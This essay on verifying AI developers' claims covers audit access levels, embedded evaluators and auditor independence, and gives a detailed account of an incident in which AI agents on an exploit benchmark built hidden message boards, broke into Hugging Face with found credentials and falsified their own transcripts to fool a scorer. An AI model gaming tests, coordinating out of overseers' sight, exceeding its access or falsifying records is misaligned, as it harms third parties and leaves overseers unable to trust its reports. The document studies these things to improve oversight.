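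The same caution applies to company scorecards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of them may protect their weights well without saying so, since a detailed description could help a thief.

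### Private variants on a public leaderboard

An outsider can't detect selective reporting from a published score alone, even if the score is accurate. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The best of many scores tends to overstate a model's ability, for the reasons already given for repeated tests.

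The study also has weaknesses. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of the developers the study criticised. The researchers inferred who owned the anonymous models from the models' own statements about who had made them, which Cai and colleagues found to be unreliable evidence, so the count of 27 could be somewhat off.

The leaderboard's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing. In their view, a developer that submits fewer versions isn't being treated unfairly. They also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because the public can't try them.

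That last argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the number of versions secret. The operators could print "best of 27" beside a score without naming or ranking the other 26. Readers would then know how much to discount the score.

Readers also need to know which version of a model earned a score. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the operators added it to the leaderboard. Meta's announcement had described the high-scoring version as experimental, but readers who saw only the leaderboard entry could easily get the wrong impression. Anyone with access to both versions could discover the difference by testing them, but only Meta and the operators had a full record of the private trials.

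### What outsiders can refute and what they cannot confirm

How far an investigator can test a claim depends on the access the developer provides. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare four kinds.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from, and how carefully the developer cleaned and balanced it | How the model behaves, since the same data can produce a fair or an unfair system |
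| Training procedure | What the developer trained the model to do well, and what quality checks it ran | How the model behaves, since one procedure can produce very different models |
| Untrained model | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts fit together | How the model behaves after training |
| Trained model | How the model responds to inputs that the auditor chooses | What the developer intended, and how it made the model |

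Cen and colleagues prefer access to the trained model because the auditor can test the product itself. Their comparison assumes that what the developer hands over is genuine. An investigator who suspects concealment has to check this, which can be difficult. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that existing consumer and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that nobody can yet reliably verify such disclosures by examining the model.

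In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to see a model's internals because its behaviour depends on where and how people use it, and no black-box test covers every setting. This is a sound argument against relying on black-box tests. They also expect that inspecting the internals would reveal harmful abilities in any setting, which looks optimistic given the mixed results of white-box tools in auditing games.

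Even with good access, an audit's verdict can depend on who has the burden of proof. *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* (Cen and Alur) treats an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, much as a criminal trial presumes innocence. The auditor rejects the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations of a certain kind. An auditor samples 100 such conversations and finds no dangerous instructions. By the formula given earlier for sampling records, a true rate of 1 per cent would still produce a clean sample 37 per cent of the time. An auditor who presumes that the developer complies therefore has no reason to object, while one who presumes that it doesn't needs more evidence before approving the model. There is a good case for putting the burden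 of proof on the developer when it controls the evidence, because it can usually supply more evidence at less cost than anyone else.

Outsiders can refute a claim much more easily than they can confirm it. If a developer claims that its model can't write working malware, one working example from the model refutes the claim, but even after a hundred failed attempts, another might succeed. A claim about a rate takes more work to refute, but a large enough sample of ordinary use can do it, as road tests did with Volkswagen's claims about its cars' emissions.

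A clean result also covers only the period of testing. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller may pass a check and later serve a different model.

Some of a developer's claims can't be checked by testing its product. A developer might say that it found no serious problems before release, that it ran each test only once, or that it isn't using a more dangerous model internally. Asking the public model more questions wouldn't verify any of these claims, because the evidence is in the company's records and its staff's memories.

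## Audits inside the company

Auditors who work inside a company can read its records and question its staff, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of AI developers by how much confidence they can give.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Access | Main methods | Concealment it can reveal | Concealment it can miss | Estimated cost |
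|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought; written statements from the company | A few weeks or months of the auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | Only glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents | Any intentional concealment, including hidden systems and training runs | $300,000–600,000 |
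| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents | Months of work; repeating some of the company's own tests; interviews across departments | Cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Years of continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
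| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent audit teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They thought AAL-1 audits were already possible in January 2026 and AAL-2 would become possible in early to mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do such assessments and would benefit from demand for them.

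An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on representations, which are formal statements by the company that the auditor accepts without checking. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A developer hiding a second, more dangerous model would be just as likely to get this result as one with nothing to hide.

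AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Repeating the company's tests is a good way to expose selective reporting. In the earlier example of a developer that ran a test five times and published one pass, the pass was only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If an auditor then ran the test three more times and the model passed each time, that result would be 91 times as probable for a safe model. AAL-2 auditors also check that customers are getting the model they audited. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest.

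At AAL-3, nothing in the company is off limits to auditors by default. They still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to take every chance to deceive its auditors wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded deceiver. Its audit teams work independently and share no tools or suppliers, so deceiving one team doesn't deceive the others. Specialists also try to defeat the verification methods. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

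They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as existing auditing standards allow. An auditor is better placed to do this than the public, because the auditor knows what they asked for and the company's stated reason for refusing.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows what four large developers would accept in a voluntary audit. METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

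Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. Testing internal models reduces the risk of portfolio blindness, but a company that wanted to hide its strongest model could have offered METR its second strongest.

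METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. These terms didn't become standard. A month later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. A statement at the top of the report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. This is useful because it comes from people who saw the missing material, but the companies could still have removed a lot, including embarrassing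 details. METR says that some details supporting its main claims were removed without a note in the text.

METR openly says that it accepted such terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies. This affected both the design of the audit and the decisions METR made during it. It rarely contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore can't infer much about a company from the absence of criticism.

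METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. It describes the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to hold companies robustly to account, and wants clearer rules on disclosure next time.

### Silent exit

Any company could also leave the pilot without the public finding out, at any time before it approved non-public information for the report. It could therefore read METR's private findings, dislike them and withdraw. METR names four participants. There is no evidence that a fifth left, but the published report would look the same if one had.

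An example with invented numbers shows how much information this hides. Suppose 100 companies join an audit and the auditor's private findings are damning for 20 of them. Of those 20, 16 leave. Of the other 80, 8 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage. If the auditor publishes the names of the 24 companies that left, a reader can work out that the chance that any one of them had damning findings is 67 per cent (16 of 24).

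Now suppose that companies leave silently, and that another 100 companies never joined, 20 of which would also have had damning findings. The reader can't tell which of the 124 companies missing from the report left, so the chance that any one of them had or would have had damning findings is now 29 per cent (36 of 124). The right to leave silently makes the companies with the worst findings look much like companies that never joined.

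It also affects what the reader can conclude about the industry. In this example, 4 of the 76 companies that stayed had damning findings, or 5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all those that joined. Someone who treated the published results as typical would greatly underestimate how common damning findings are.

A reasonable argument for letting companies leave an audit silently is that cautious companies might refuse to join if leaving looked like an admission of guilt. The public would then learn nothing about any of them. An auditor could compromise by publishing how many companies started and how many finished, without naming those that left. But there are so few large AI developers that readers might guess the names.

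### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, mainly by its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic, METR and an internal team both saw evidence that was not in the report, and both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version would leave out, and it commented on Anthropic's redactions. The report and the review went through several revisions, which probably made them more accurate, but revision can also remove claims that an auditor would otherwise have criticised in public.

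A second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. METR wrote separate reviews of two versions of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR saw for that earlier work, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The sharpest criticism came in May 2026, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR noted significant problems with the report, including in its analytical rigour. The risk could still be very low, since METR was judging the argument for it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one that took account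 of the planned changes. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before the revision.

An unfavourable review also makes the favourable ones more informative. If METR never published criticism, it would be as likely to approve a weak report as a strong one. The arrangement continued after the criticism, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November 2026.

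### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access."

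Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work on these terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The table compares five of the arrangements, using details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

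| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One narrow subject | Anthropic must approve publication |
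| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, over four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview | OpenAI can request redactions; special rules cover what employees say |
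| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, many transcripts and selected tests, over six weeks | OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

Many researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

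The limits on interviews matter most for detecting concealment. If OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews, it can leave out employees who know something damaging. If another employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage anyone with something damaging to report.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule helps keep employees' mistakes out of what Apollo publishes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

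This right to describe refusals is a clear improvement on silent exit. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers can then ask why OpenAI refused a particular request. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this right an essential part of the pilot.

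Anthropic must approve SecureBio's review and could block an unfavourable one, so a favourable review is weaker evidence. Transluce can publish criticism, but not about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which outsiders have no other way to test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. For other findings, readers need to know what the evaluators first found as well as what remained after the repairs.

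Thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules and commitments. An AAL-2 audit would check, for example, whether staff followed the required steps before releasing a model.

Brundage and colleagues' forecast for AAL-2 therefore looks a little early. METR's work at Anthropic probably meets most of the access requirements, but it began in October, not by the middle of the year. OpenAI's evaluators have some AAL-2 access, but to narrower subjects. Technology doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

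AAL-3 looks doubtful in early 2027. It would require white-box access to every model and continuous access to internal messages about safety, but METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models and no evaluator at OpenAI can read Slack. One element of AAL-4 has been tried, however. METR's list of publications describes an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

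### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with good access may still write a misleading report if the company can punish an honest one. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to commission pollution audits. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 plants in which independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

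Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Out of 100 plants, 93 would get a clean report although only 41 complied, so at least 52 of the clean reports would be false. For someone who knew the true share, a clean report would lower the estimated chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

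For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also rechecked a random sample of readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one helped.

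Evidence from factory inspections fits this pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when they had visited the factory before. The study was observational, so better factories might have been more willing to pay. But the finding on repeat visits is a warning for embedded evaluators, who may work beside the same people for months.

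An auditor that sells a client other services has a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. US law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, although the company still pays, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work.

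AI developers currently choose their evaluators, and the financial arrangements between them vary. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire's position is also awkward because its main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

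Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and office space. This removes the most obvious conflict, but a developer can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report shows that the need for continued access can affect what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

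Someone with power over the company's managers should see the full findings, since redactions may hide the most serious ones from everyone else. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. This is better than giving the report only to the executives whose decisions it examines, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose that an outside oversight body read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself, and that someone other than the developer fund the auditors.

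### Compulsory audits

The embedded evaluations are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company can abandon a voluntary programme when it expects bad results, and the public may not be able to tell whether that was the reason.

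Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it much harder for a company to drop its audits unnoticed, because the public knows which companies must be audited and can ask about any missing reports. It doesn't by itself make the reports truthful. Gujarat also required audits of industrial plants, but most reports that a plant met the limit on particle pollution were false until someone other than the plants chose, paid and checked the auditors.

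Gujarat's reform would be hard to apply to AI. Assigning auditors at random works best with a large pool of qualified people who have no ties to the companies. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes only a handful of small groups doing this work, and several of them have already worked with the developers they would audit. Rechecking an audit is also harder. An engineer can climb a chimney and measure the smoke again, but a second AI auditor would need the same access to confidential systems as the first.

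## An investigation on the suspect's premises: the Hugging Face incident

Audits mostly examine how a company works from day to day, but after an incident an investigator has to find out what happened on particular days, usually from the company's own records. METR did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, with help from Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators described the weaknesses of their evidence in unusual detail, so readers can judge how far to trust each finding.

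### The attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, which tests how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators say they unintentionally made this impossible for about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up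 such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the next afternoon hundreds of agents were attacking the company. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in total. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and on 16 July it disclosed the intrusion, before it knew whose model was responsible.

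### What OpenAI allowed

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Both sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
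- Did they collaborate?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The question is sensible, although the answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a pattern. A pattern was a real possibility because, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

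The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's internal investigation. None of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's staff knew or when. The investigation was therefore hardly designed to reveal concealment by OpenAI, though it could reveal concealment by the agents.

OpenAI set the start date as 26 June, when it said agents first gained administrator access to the software store, and the end date as 13 July, when it said they made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR found support for the end date in the transcripts but had no authority to check the start date. OpenAI has said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

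Even within those dates, the evidence is very uneven. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which by its own account erased all earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical to the incident had happened in the rest of that period, and they had to take its word for this. The report describes in detail how agents set up a message board on 8 July, but the single June transcript shows that agents already had one almost two weeks earlier.

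OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't interpret the paraphrased excerpts for themselves, which matters because the reasoning is terse and often cryptic, and METR wasn't sure what some of it meant.

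The investigators also couldn't use the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been wise, but it prevented the most direct test of the agents' motives, which would have been to change the task and see whether they still misbehaved.

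### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

METR's timeline of the investigation shows how much the findings depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A search for signs of the steps in the intrusion | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | A basic picture of the messages and the agents' reasoning; great uncertainty about how well the agents coordinated |
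| 15–16 August | 1,196, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones | A simple search for use of the main message board | Who wrote and read the messages, how the joint projects developed, and the discovery of falsified records |

The first search missed most of the attack. It looked for things like mentions of Hugging Face's systems and of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This was a reasonable way to start, and there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone with it.

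The investigators discovered this by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for their authors in the 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25 per cent of them.

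METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed that way because collecting everything would take much longer. On 7 August the investigators submitted a draft warning that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later OpenAI invited them back to examine a more complete set of data. METR's right to describe the gaps publicly probably helped bring this about, since a report with that warning would have done little to reassure anyone.

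Selecting transcripts by use of the message board was a better method because it didn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like, and it was simple enough for the investigators to understand exactly what it would miss.

The investigators also used the wider set to correct mistakes. They found that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of some joint project, as they had thought. One agent with that name had sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

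The most important discovery of the third visit was that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this partly because they had more data, but also because they changed how they searched. If falsified transcripts were as common in the first set as in the final one, the investigators already had about 20 of them on their second visit, and their early searches for deception missed them. They found many more after they added a search specifically for tampering.

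### Checking whether the data was complete

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their check with the larger set. They drew 100 random messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased part of it. It couldn't find the author of the remaining message. METR's breakdown lists seven messages, not six, for which only the agent was identified, which would bring the total to 101.

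METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. A sample of 100 messages only just supports the first figure. If agents outside the set had written 5 per cent of the messages, a random sample of that size would include at most one of theirs about 4 per cent of the time.

This is a good check because it can fail, as it did on the earlier set, and because it compares two records that are hard to alter consistently. To hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to withhold the agent's transcript and delete its messages from the board. Other agents often replied to messages by name, so their transcripts might still have revealed the missing agent.

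But both records came from OpenAI, and the check applies only to agents that posted on this board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without posting anything, it could be missing from the transcripts and the check wouldn't detect the gap. Agents also communicated in other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages in the store. METR's findings were consistent with this estimate, but METR didn't investigate it carefully.

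The board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the store. METR found agents that had tried to delete messages but none that had succeeded. However, it had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false records of commands or results. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool the scorer they imagined was reading their transcripts. They rarely seemed to be thinking of human readers, but the investigators had to rely on the same transcripts.

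All the falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests. METR couldn't rule out larger ones, since a skilful falsification would be harder to notice, but it thought them unlikely because it had looked for subtler cases and found none. There is also a large gap between these crude tests and a falsification that leaves no trace, so METR would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate severity.

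The argument about intermediate attempts holds only if METR's search would have caught them. If there were five, a search with a 60 per cent chance of catching each one would miss all five about 1 per cent of the time, but a search with a 10 per cent chance would do so 59 per cent of the time. METR doesn't know its detection rate, but it knows the search missed several real cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. The intermediate stage may also have been short. The agents shared their first widely used technique on 9 July and had a far more powerful one by the morning of 11 July.

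The agents' reasoning better supports METR's conclusion. When a falsification worked, agents wrote about it openly in their chains of thought. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The agents also shared successful techniques on the board, so one that had learned to falsify its record on a large scale would probably have announced it there. METR saw no such announcement but admits it didn't look thoroughly. It already had the messages, so a thorough search would have been a fairly easy way to strengthen its case.

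Large undetected falsification therefore looks unlikely in the transcripts from 7 to 13 July. But that judgement depends heavily on the agents' motive. If the agents wanted to deceive human investigators, they had good reason to keep the plan out of their reasoning and off the board, which would make the searches much less informative.

### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially as many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

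Some of the analysts' mistakes were plain errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects it failed to catch other errors. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it replied that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

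GPT-5.6 Sol may also have misled METR deliberately. METR didn't notice any specific lies but wasn't confident it would have detected one. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this cooperation might encourage more of it.

These problems affect some findings much more than others. A person can check a quoted message against the original, and the investigators read many messages themselves. A finding that something hardly ever happened is much harder to check, because someone would have to read what the analyst passed over. METR reports that agents very rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, which is also what an overly sympathetic analyst would report. It found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misbehaviour, and none in which an agent did so. Sympathy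 is a less likely explanation for this result, since an analyst that favoured the agents would have had reason to point out their good intentions.

Investigators could measure how much an AI analyst misses by adding transcripts with known deception to those it reviews and counting how many of the added ones it reports. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer and read the passages on which the two models disagree. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but a model with public weights could run on OpenAI's own computers.

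Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that in the company's own earlier analysis, staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, on Hugging Face's machines. METR ran into the same obstacle at OpenAI, which solved it by giving the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. This helped, but the investigators then depended on the company they were investigating for their main analytical tool.

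### The record that OpenAI didn't write

Hugging Face also had its own evidence of what the agents had done. It published a full technical report on 27 July, a month before METR's, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The agents' own activity produced this record too, but Hugging Face recovered it without relying on OpenAI to choose what to hand over.

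The two accounts agree on the course of the attack. noze gives Hugging Face's count for each day:

| Date | Actions that Hugging Face recovered | What METR found in OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents gain control of an outside sandbox, which they later use to stage the attack |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
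| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running early in the day |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

If OpenAI had withheld most of its transcripts from 12 July, for example, comparing the rest with the 3,892 actions that Hugging Face counted that day would have revealed the gap. An investigator could also match individual actions in the transcripts with those in Hugging Face's data. This would test for both missing transcripts and falsified commands, since an agent that hid an attack from its own transcript might still have left a trace in Hugging Face's data. METR used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, but this kind of matching isn't among the main methods it describes.

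The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

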